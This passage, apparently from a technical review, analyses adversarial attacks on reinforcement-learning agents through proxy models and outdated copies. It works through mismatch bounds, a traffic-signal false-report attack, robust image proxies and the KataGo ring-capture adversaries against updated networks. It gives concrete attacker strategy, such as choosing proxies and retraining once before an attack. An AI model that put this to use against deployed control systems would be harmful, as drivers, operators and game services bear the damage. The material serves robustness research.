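|P_victim − P_proxy| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

With ε at 0.01 and H at 100, the limit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63 percentage points. An adversary that beats the proxy 90% of the time might beat the victim only 27% of the time. With ε at 0.001, the limit is 9.5 points, and the same adversary would beat the victim at least 80% of the time.

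No tighter limit is possible without knowing more about the game. Suppose the proxy makes a fatal blunder on 1% of its moves and the victim never does. An adversary that just waits will win 63% of 100-move games against the proxy and none against the victim. The proxy must match the victim even more closely in longer games. In a football game of 3,000 steps, ε would have to be below 0.000035 to keep the gap in win rates under ten percentage points.

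The calculation also limits how much an attacker loses by training on the proxy. Let b be the largest possible gap between any adversary's scores against the proxy and the victim. The attacker chooses the adversary that scores best against the proxy, which may score up to b lower against the victim. This choice may pass over the best adversary against the victim, because that one can score up to b lower against the proxy. The chosen adversary can therefore fall short of the best possible attack by at most 2b, or 19 points when ε is 0.001 and H is 100.

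Some attackers want to reduce the victim's return instead of winning a match. If every reward lies between 0 and R, and the first step is step 0, the two runs have diverged by step t with probability at most (t + 1)ε. The reward at that step can then differ by at most R. Discounting and adding up the steps gives

Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) εR = εR / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how many future rewards count, and the other reflects how many chances the two runs have had to diverge. With γ at 0.99, R at 1 and ε at 0.001, the returns differ by at most 10, out of a largest possible return of 100. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives a bound of 100, which is no tighter than the largest possible return. Using the exact chance of divergence, 1 − (1 − ε)^(t + 1), lowers this bound to about 50.

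### Why agreement in ordinary play is not enough

The calculation requires a small mismatch in every state, but researchers usually measure the average mismatch in ordinary play. A position that comes up once in 10,000 ordinary moves adds at most 0.0001 to that average, even if the two models behave completely differently in it. An adversary that steers every match into that position will encounter the difference every time. For example, an imitator trained on KataGo's normal games might predict nearly all of its moves but still defend the ring of stones that KataGo leaves to be captured.

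A small ε is also hard to confirm, even for ordinary play. If two deterministic models choose the same action in all of 3,000 independently chosen states, their true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.001, at 95% confidence.

Copies of image classifiers tend to differ from the original where an attacker most needs them to match. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) compared copies with their targets by fidelity, the classifier's version of action agreement. Fidelity did not exceed the target's own accuracy, and the unpredictable part of copying lay mainly in the images that the target classified wrongly. The study calculates the share of the target's mistakes that a copy reproduces as

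(fidelity − joint accuracy) / (1 − target accuracy)

where joint accuracy is the share of images that both classify correctly. Suppose the target is right on 95% of images, the copy agrees with it on 94%, and both are right on 92%. They then share a mistake on 2% of images, out of the 5% that the target gets wrong. The copy has reproduced only 40% of the target's mistakes, despite agreeing with it 94% of the time.

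A classifier's wrong label on a normal image is not quite the same as a weakness that appears only under attack. Chen and colleagues' CartPole replicas come closer to showing such a weakness, because they matched their victims' rewards in ordinary play but lacked the watermarks.

A developer can get a more useful figure by measuring the mismatch during the attack. If the adversary plays practice matches against the proxy, the developer can run the victim on the same states and add up the total variation over each match. The adversary's win probabilities against the proxy and the victim can differ by at most the average of these sums. For example, an average mismatch of 0.001 per move over 100 moves allows a gap of at most ten percentage points, even if the models differ greatly in states that the adversary never visits. An attacker who can query the victim could do the same, but one who has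 only recordings could not, because the recordings don't show how the victim would respond in those matches.

### Why a poor proxy can still work

An attack on observations can succeed despite many mismatches between the proxy and the victim, because the errors in the gradient partly cancel. In the worst case, though, any mismatch could make the attack fail.

Suppose the victim's loss has slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 with respect to three inputs, and the proxy's slopes are 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. The fast gradient sign method, applied to the proxy, raises the first input and lowers the other two, each by the full amount allowed. For each unit of change, the victim's loss rises by 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. An attacker with the victim's gradient would have raised the third input instead, increasing the loss by 0.8. The attack through the proxy therefore achieves 0.6 / 0.8 = 75% of the possible effect,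 even though the proxy's third slope has the wrong sign and three times the correct magnitude.

If w is the share of the victim's total slope that has the wrong sign in the proxy, the attack keeps 1 − 2w of its effect. Here w is 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5%. If w were 40%, the attack would keep 20% of its effect, and the attacker would need a perturbation about five times as large, provided the network stays roughly linear over that distance. An attack using random signs has no effect on average. If the limit applies to the total change instead of each input, the share kept equals the gradient alignment, which is 68% for these two models.

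An attack through a proxy that raises the victim's loss 75% as much as an attack using the victim's own gradient may succeed just as often, or never. Suppose the attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, and this raises the victim's loss by 0.06 using the proxy's gradient and by 0.08 using the victim's. Both attacks succeed if a rise of 0.05 is enough to change the victim's action, but the proxy attack fails if it takes 0.07. A larger perturbation would make both succeed again, so experiments that allow large perturbations can make a poor proxy look as good as the victim's own weights.

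Inkawhich and colleagues looked for this kind of resemblance in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. They mapped which parts of the screen most affected each network. The map for the imitator, which had learned to predict the victim's actions, looked most like the victim's. The network that predicted returns was less sensitive to the submarine and more sensitive to the objects around it, and the one that predicted the next frame responded to everything that moved. Attack strength generally followed the same order. But they compared the maps by eye and reported no numerical measure of alignment.

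The choice of training algorithm may affect alignment too. Chen and colleagues think closer gradients explain why perturbations transferred better between Pong agents trained with the same algorithm, a pattern Huang and colleagues had also seen. But *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the choice of proxy made little difference in Pong and Qbert. Its attacker, a network that learns to generate perturbations, trained on 40,000 recorded sequences of play from one, two or three agents, each trained with a different algorithm. The attacks were about equally strong, though those trained on several agents' play took longer to become stable. All three algorithms were actor-critic methods, so the agents may have been too similar to reveal much of a difference.

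### A traffic controller and a proxy that is right 79% of the time

Saleh and colleagues varied the proxy's accuracy while keeping the victim and the attack the same. Their victim controls the traffic lights in a simulation of a real four-way junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, it receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes, 16 numbers in all, and chooses one of eight signal phases.

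The attacker sees four of the 16 numbers, the ones for its own two lanes, and the chosen phase. It trains a small network on two episodes of normal traffic to predict the phase. This proxy is right 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a proxy given all 16 numbers. The attacker then takes ten gradient steps through its proxy to decide how many false vehicles to add to its own queues, the only change it can make.

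The table gives the average waiting time across the network, in seconds, over eight simulations. Without an attack, the average was 5.3 seconds.

| Attacker | Up to 10 false vehicles a lane | Up to 20 false vehicles a lane |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with 79% accuracy | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Proxy with 99% accuracy | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| No proxy, always reports the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| No proxy, reports random numbers of vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |

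The 79% proxy did nearly as much harm as the 99% proxy, and slightly more at the higher limit. A formal test over 16 simulations could not confirm that their effects were within two seconds of each other, so Saleh and colleagues call them comparable rather than equivalent.

The researchers also ran ten simulations with an attacker that had the victim's gradients. When this attacker could add at most ten false vehicles per lane, and only on its own approach, it raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the 79% proxy. The wait reached 56.4 seconds only when they dropped the physical limits and let the attacker raise or lower any of the 16 numbers.

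The attacker can change only two numbers, the queue lengths in its own lanes, and can only increase them, so it knows the right signs before it builds a proxy. The gradient steps usually push both numbers to the maximum, as the rule without a proxy does. An attacker who can shift thousands of pixels up or down does not know the right signs in advance. Even in this setting, the advantage of full gradients became large once the attacker could change every number in either direction.

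False reports work by attracting green time to the attacker's approach, which was green 46% of the time in normal conditions, 66% with up to ten false vehicles per lane and 72% with up to 20. With up to ten, waits on that approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while waits on the other three rose from 3.2 to 14.8. Saleh and colleagues suggest that the proxy is still useful for choosing between disrupting traffic generally and gaining green time for the attacker. But the rule without a proxy had almost the same effect, with waits of 2.1 seconds on the attacker's approach and 18.3 on the others. The proxy did let the attacker act less often, on 77% of decisions instead of all of them.

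The attack still worked with 20% more or 20% less traffic. It also worked on five more controllers trained in the same way, but less well. With up to ten false vehicles per lane, their average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the worst affected reached 13.3 seconds, so the main victim was unusually easy to attack. (The paper's list of limitations wrongly describes all the results as coming from one controller.) Even with 20 false vehicles per lane, the main victim kept traffic moving better than a fixed timetable, which produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds.

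The study is a preprint that covers one junction, with a small proxy of two hidden layers and a victim of similar size. It is good evidence that the proxy's accuracy can be unimportant when physical limits leave the attacker few choices, but much weaker evidence about attacks on camera images or about practice opponents.

### Robust image models make better proxies

Attacks made on some proxies transfer well even when the proxy isn't especially close to the victim. The best evidence comes from image classifiers and concerns adversarial training, a defence that trains a network on perturbed images so that small changes are less likely to fool it. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether networks trained this way also make better proxies. They used four small networks as proxies and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained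 version of each. They perturbed 2,000 images, changing pixel values by up to 16 levels on the 256-level scale, and measured how many the targets still classified correctly.

| Training of the proxy | Accuracy of robust targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust proxies did more damage than ordinary ones to both kinds of target. Awad and colleagues think this is because robust networks rely on features that many networks share. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. Damage to the ostrich's shape is likely to confuse any network, including those that damage to the background might not affect. Ordinary proxies also worked well when the target was a larger network from the same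 family, so an attacker who knows the target's architecture has another option.

The robust networks in this study were only mildly robust. They had trained against changes of up to 2 steps, an eighth of the size used in the attack. This agrees with *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), which found that among attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, those made with slightly robust proxies transferred best. More robust proxies helped mainly against targets that had defences of their own.

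According to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), stronger adversarial training makes the proxy's gradients less like an ordinary target's, but it also makes the proxy smoother, meaning that its gradient changes less from one point to the next. A direction calculated on a smooth network is less likely to depend on a local quirk of that network. With a little adversarial training, the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss in gradient alignment, so an attacker choosing between two proxies could do better with the one whose gradients are less like the victim's.

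Making a proxy more robust does not reliably make its attacks more successful. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended classifiers by robustness and used representatives from the ranking as proxies to attack the others with nine methods. The correlation between a proxy's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the method. All 68 classifiers had defences, so this result does not contradict the finding that robust proxies work better than ordinary ones. Success could also rise with a little robustness and then fall, which a correlation might not show.

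The size of the perturbations is a more serious concern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the common test, which allows changes of up to 16 steps per pixel and counts any wrong answer as a success, can exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Changes that large may distort an image enough to confuse a target for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Awad and colleagues used the same limit and definition of success. Distortion alone would not explain why robust proxies beat ordinary ones at the same limit, but the gap might be smaller in a stricter test.

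Attackers would like a score that identifies a good proxy in advance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes one that compares models on 100 correctly classified images. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) had less success with general measures of similarity between networks, because transfer depended more on the particular architecture than on the scores. Any score may also be limited in what it can predict. According to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), the exact boundary between a network's decisions shifts somewhat chaotically with small changes in training, so it is hard to predict whether a single perturbed image will fool the victim, even when the average success rate is stable enough to estimate.

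These experiments did not involve reinforcement-learning agents. An attacker could easily add small perturbations when training an imitator, but the resulting proxy would need testing on an agent that acts over many steps.

### The results side by side

The studies of reinforcement-learning agents, together with the image experiment, give the following picture.

| Study | How close the proxy was | What the attack achieved |
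|---|---|---|
| Saleh and colleagues, traffic lights | 79% or 99% action agreement | Average wait of 15.4 or 16.7 seconds, up from 5.3 |
| Casper, football | 67% action agreement | Adversaries trained on the proxy did well against the victim at once |
| Chen and colleagues | Jensen-Shannon divergence below 0.05 in 97% of CartPole states | In Pong, more perturbations transferred when the algorithms matched |
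| Behzadan and Hsu, CartPole, DQN victim | Not measured; 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations | 3, 78 or 175 changed actions per 500 steps |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, Atari | Maps of important pixels, compared by eye | Imitator about as harmful as a separately trained agent |
| Wang and colleagues, Go | Not measured; predictions with or without the victim's search | 88% or 15% of games won |
| Andam and colleagues, teams of agents | Not measured; 5,000 steps of imitation | Attacks without a proxy did as well or better in 6 of 10 food-gathering tasks |
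| Awad and colleagues, images | Not measured; ordinary or adversarial training | Robust targets' accuracy of 48% or 13% |

Pooling these rows into a single curve of attack strength against closeness would be a mistake. The two figures for action agreement are not comparable, because the traffic controller has eight actions and the football agent has 19, and neither study reports how often a proxy would be right if it always guessed the most common action. The number of recorded observations measures the attacker's effort, not the proxy's closeness, and the same effort produced very different results for Behzadan and Hsu's three victims.

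The outcomes also aren't measured on the same scale. A changed action may not hurt the victim's performance, since a cart can recover from one wrong push, while a lost game of Go is final. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the proxy matched the victim in one game and how well attacks transferred in another.

Several of the comparisons also change more than how closely the proxy matches the victim. Adversarial training affects a network's smoothness, accuracy and choice of features together, and adding the victim's search in Go changes the compute each prediction takes as well as its accuracy. A reliable curve would need one victim, one attack and many proxies of varying quality, with agreement and gradient alignment measured in the states that the attack produces. Saleh and colleagues came closest to this, but they had only two proxies, and their attack worked just as well without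 either.

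## What happens when the victim changes after it is copied

A copy exactly matches only the version of the victim it was taken from. Once the developer changes the victim's weights, the copy becomes an approximation, and the attacker cannot tell how good it is without testing it against the new version. How much this matters depends on how the victim changes.

| The victim | What the attacker's copy is worth | Example |
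|---|---|---|
| Stays frozen | Exact for as long as the operator leaves the victim alone | A car's controller, validated and then fixed |
| Gets periodic updates | Exact until the next release, then approximate | KataGo's published networks |
| Learns continually | Approximate almost at once | A robot that keeps training while it works |
| Is a fine-tuned version of a public model | Approximate from the start, but free | A company's private version of a published robot policy |

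The same program can belong in more than one row. KataGo's developer keeps releasing new networks, but someone who runs a KataGo bot may keep the same network for years.

Continual learning is the hardest case for an attacker and the one with the least evidence. The attacker can no longer treat the victim as a fixed part of the environment, and two robots that started with identical weights may end up with different ones. But an attacker can also teach a learning victim the wrong behavior, as Behzadan and Munir showed by corrupting the training of a Pong agent. In all the experiments below, the victim stayed fixed during each match and changed between versions.

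### How quickly a copy could go out of date

The worst-case calculation for practice opponents gives a rough estimate of how long a copy remains useful. Suppose each update changes the victim's action probabilities by a total variation of at most u in every state. At worst the changes add up, so after k updates the old copy differs from the victim by at most ku. In a match where the victim makes 100 moves, a mismatch of 0.001 can change the adversary's chance of winning by at most 9.5 percentage points. If u is 0.0001, the mismatch stays within 0.001 for ten updates, or ten weeks if the developer updates the victim weekly.

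An attacker would struggle to use this timetable, because measuring u requires access to the updated victim. The timetable also fails when the developer trains the victim against the attack. Such an update may completely change what the victim does in the few positions the attack depends on, while hardly affecting ordinary play.

### Old and new versions of KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested one attack on published KataGo networks of different ages. They took versions of the cyclic-adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of stones, from many stages of its training and played them against three KataGo networks without search.

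| KataGo network | Blocks of layers | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 39 | 6 | 45 million |
| Checkpoint 127 | 20 | 5.3 billion |
| Checkpoint 505, the newest at the time | 40 | 11.8 billion |

Early in its training, the adversary learned to beat checkpoint 39 but did poorly against checkpoints 127 and 505. Once it could beat checkpoint 505, it also did well against checkpoint 127, but not against checkpoint 39. Measured by training steps, checkpoint 39 is less than half a percent of the way through KataGo's training, and checkpoint 127 is about 45%. Wang and colleagues describe checkpoint 127 as about a quarter of the way through, which is correct by number of checkpoints.

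The attack therefore worked across more than half of KataGo's training and failed only against a network that had barely begun to train. Age may not be the only reason, since the networks also grew from 6 blocks to 40. The failure of the early attack is the more relevant result for an attacker with an outdated copy, who needs an attack on an old version to work on a newer one. But few attackers would have only a copy as primitive as checkpoint 39.

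An adversary that keeps training against newer versions can also get worse at beating older ones. The pass-adversary, which tricks KataGo into ending the game too soon, began training against checkpoint 127 and finished against checkpoint 505. For much of its training, it won more than 90% of its games against both. By the end, it still won nearly every game against checkpoint 505, but only about 22% against checkpoint 127. An attacker who expects some operators to run old versions should keep the old adversaries too.

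### Training KataGo on the attack

Beginning in mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The cyclic adversary's results then declined steadily. Against a network released in May 2023, it won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits per move, though with so few games its true win rate could still have been as high as 7%. When KataGo played with almost no search, the adversary won 119 of 2,050 games.

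Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the updated networks for another 1,154.9 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), about half as many as the original training took. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games when KataGo had 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

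Each percentage point of win rate had taken more computing than against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacking KataGo require too much computing. Over the following year, several of the same researchers tested this by attacking networks from December 2023 and May 2024 (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). By then Go players had found other versions of the ring attack, and the developer had raised the share of games that started from prepared positions to a few tenths of a percent.

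| KataGo network | KataGo's total training, GPU-days | Adversary's retraining, GPU-days | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The attack did not start to require more compute. KataGo used about 8,000 GPU-days of training between the last two networks in the table, and the attackers needed 293 to catch up. The 8,000 figure overstates the compute spent on defence, since nearly all of that training went into playing better in general. The attackers had also improved their training settings, so some of the saving came from experience. Even so, the results give no sign that exploiting KataGo was on its way to requiring an impractical amount of compute.

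### Ordinary updates and targeted ones

For the December 2023 attack, the researchers tried to keep up with changes to KataGo by training their adversary against 17 networks released between August and December, about one a week. They then tested it against a December network slightly newer than any of these, and it still won 65% of games.

Tseng and colleagues found that the adversary could still beat every network of that design until February 2024, when the developer added positions from its games to KataGo's training. By then KataGo had trained for roughly 970 million more steps than the last network the adversary had practised against. Those months of ordinary updates included training on older ring positions, but they did not stop the attack. Training on this adversary's positions stopped it quickly, and the adversary won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

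Another attack, the gift-adversary, also failed against a later network. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition prevent KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but none of 200 against the May 2024 network. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions, although the attack had seemed to threaten only recent versions. Apparently the weakness was older than the attack, and the adversary had overfitted to one version.

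Following every release may not be the best use of an attacker's time. To beat the May 2024 network, the researchers retrained the May 2023 adversary against the new network alone. This took about a quarter of the computing used to follow KataGo through 17 releases. The retrained adversary also did better against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27% for the adversary that had followed the releases. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the long series of opponents slowed that adversary down, and that it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that an attacker could ignore most updates and make one new copy shortly before attacking.

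### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Gleave and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their simulated robot games. They retrained victims against the adversary that had beaten them, in some cases mixing in a normal opponent. The retrained victims could resist that adversary, but when the researchers ran the attack again, they got a new one that won by physically getting in the victim's way instead of confusing it from a distance. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that repeated retraining might protect a victim against a range of attacks.

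Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of retraining in Go, starting with the KataGo network that the cyclic adversary had originally beaten. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the current adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

The victims learned quickly. In the first round, the victim's win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, although the researchers continued training to 61 in the hope of a perfect record. With at least 16 visits per move, each victim usually beat all the earlier adversaries. Finding the next attack was much slower, and over the whole experiment attacking took 18 times as much computing as defending.

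The last adversary still won 59% of games against the last victim at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries captured rings, which differed in their size, their position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say a human would find every version about equally easy to stop. The victims seem to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general pattern. Retraining also weakened the victim, which lost 66% of games to the network it had started from when both played at 4,096 visits.

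The ratio of 18 to one favors the defender only if someone else finds the attacks and reports them. A developer who wants to fix faults before anyone exploits them has to find the attacks too, and so takes on the effort of both sides. KataGo's developer didn't have to, because Wang and colleagues gave him records of their games, which a real attacker would not do.

### A victim fine-tuned from a public model

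The final victim was also fine-tuned from a public network, so it gives some idea of what an attacker gains by having the base model. The original cyclic-adversary, trained on the public network, no longer worked against it. Tseng and colleagues then took an early version of that adversary, which could only just beat the public network without search, and trained it against the final victim, skipping the eight versions in between. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had some effect.

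Here the attacker learned from the public model what kind of weakness to look for, but still had to practise against the descendant. Most companies that fine-tune a public policy would be adapting it to a new task rather than defending it against a particular attack. They would have less reason than Tseng and colleagues to remove an inherited weakness, and might not know it was there. But a robot policy is very different from a Go program, and fine-tuning it for a new task could accidentally change the behaviour that the attack exploits.

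Attacks on observations may carry over more directly if fine-tuning changes the gradients only a little. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient loses effect where fine-tuning has reversed a slope. If the reversed slopes made up a tenth of the private policy's total slope, an attack computed from the public model would still have 80% of the effect of one computed from the private weights. If the company has also recalculated the normalisation statistics for its own robot, the attacker needs those as well.

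An attack may not need the victim to share weights with the copy. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go network from scratch using a vision transformer, a different architecture from KataGo's. The original cyclic-adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The transformer was weaker than KataGo and had trained for only 563 GPU-days, which may have made it easier to beat. But replacing all the weights and the architecture did not remove the weakness, and the researchers suspect that learning by self-play causes it.

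### Defenders also use outdated copies

Some developers train an agent against a copy of itself that is deliberately out of date. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this to control how hard the training is. If the attacks are too strong, the agent cannot do the task at all and learns nothing. They therefore require every attack to leave a certain return within reach:

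achievable return ≥ worst + α · (normal − worst)

Suppose an agent could earn 100 from some state without interference and 20 under the worst attack. If α is 0.6, an attack must leave the agent able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68.

Calculating this exactly would require the best possible response to every attack. The researchers instead estimate it with a lagging copy of the agent's own policy. After each cycle of training, they move the copy's weights, θ_copy, a tenth of the way towards the agent's current weights, θ:

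θ_copy ← (1 − τ) · θ_copy + τ · θ, with τ = 0.1

Each cycle, the copy's weights move a tenth of the way toward the agent's, so a weight that is 2.0 in the copy and 3.0 in the agent becomes 2.1 in the copy. If the agent then stopped changing, the gap would halve in about seven cycles. If the agent's weight kept moving at a steady rate, the copy would settle about nine cycles behind. This lag gives the agent a fairly steady target to train against.

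The copy also helps aim the attacks. The researchers pass a critic's gradient through the copy's policy to find the change in the observation that most reduces the expected return. Other networks estimate how much return the copy would still earn under attacks of different sizes, and choose the size accordingly. Because these networks learn from the current agent's experience rather than the copy's, the researchers weight each recorded step by the copy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the agent's. If the agent took an action with probability 0.6 and the copy would have taken it with probability 0.3, the step has a weight of 0.5.

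On a simulated running robot, an agent trained this way earned more reward under attack than agents trained against perturbations of random size. It also coped with a wider range of perturbations than agents trained against a single size. Schott and colleagues tested one robot, with three training runs per setting, and varied the strength of the attacks but not the lag. The results suggest that slightly old weights can produce attacks worth training against, but they don't show how old the weights can get. The developer also refreshes this copy after every cycle, whereas an outside attacker's copy would fall further behind with every update.

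### Getting a new copy

An attacker who needs up-to-date weights needs lasting access to them. This is easy when the networks are published. The owner of a car or robot normally receives updates, but an update may close the security hole that let the owner run the network, as happened with Tesla. An insider has to keep their job, and a thief has to break in again or stay hidden inside the developer's systems, risking discovery either way.

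An attacker with a learned proxy can keep recording the victim and retrain the proxy on the new data. This works only if the attacker can collect enough data between updates. If the victim changes weekly, a month of recordings would mix the behaviour of four or five different agents.

The attacker's timetable also depends on when the attack uses the copy. An adversary that needs the copy only for practice can tolerate some change in the victim, but one that uses it to predict the victim's moves during a match will be wrong wherever the new version behaves differently. The KataGo experiments don't really test this second problem, because the adversary's search queries the network it is playing against, so its predictions are current even when its training is out of date. For someone with a single stolen copy, both would be out of date. The adversary that won 81% of games against the final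 retrained victim won 13% when Tseng and colleagues switched off its search. This removed its ability to look ahead as well as its predictions, so an adversary that searched with an old copy might do better.

### What frequent updates achieve

Frequent updates alone seem to be weak protection. KataGo changed about once a week, and an attack on it kept working for months. The attack stopped working when the developer trained KataGo on it, which he could do only because he had seen it. A developer can't train in advance against an attack that the attacker keeps secret until it matters.

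Updates do make the attack harder, and how much harder depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who can run each new version privately could complete 293 GPU-days of work in about three days on 100 GPUs, or five weeks on eight. An attacker who can only play against a hosted victim is much worse off. At one game a minute, Gleave and colleagues' adversaries would have needed four weeks of practice, which would span four versions of a victim that changed weekly. If the updates did not fix the weakness, most of that practice would still be useful. If they included training on recent suspicious games, the attacker might never catch up.

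Updates also create work for the defender, since an operator who changed a safety-critical system weekly would have to validate it again every week. They also do not help much against an attacker who understands the weakness. A Go expert on Tseng and colleagues' team repeated ring attacks by hand against the retrained networks, and someone who can do that does not need a new copy each time the weights change.
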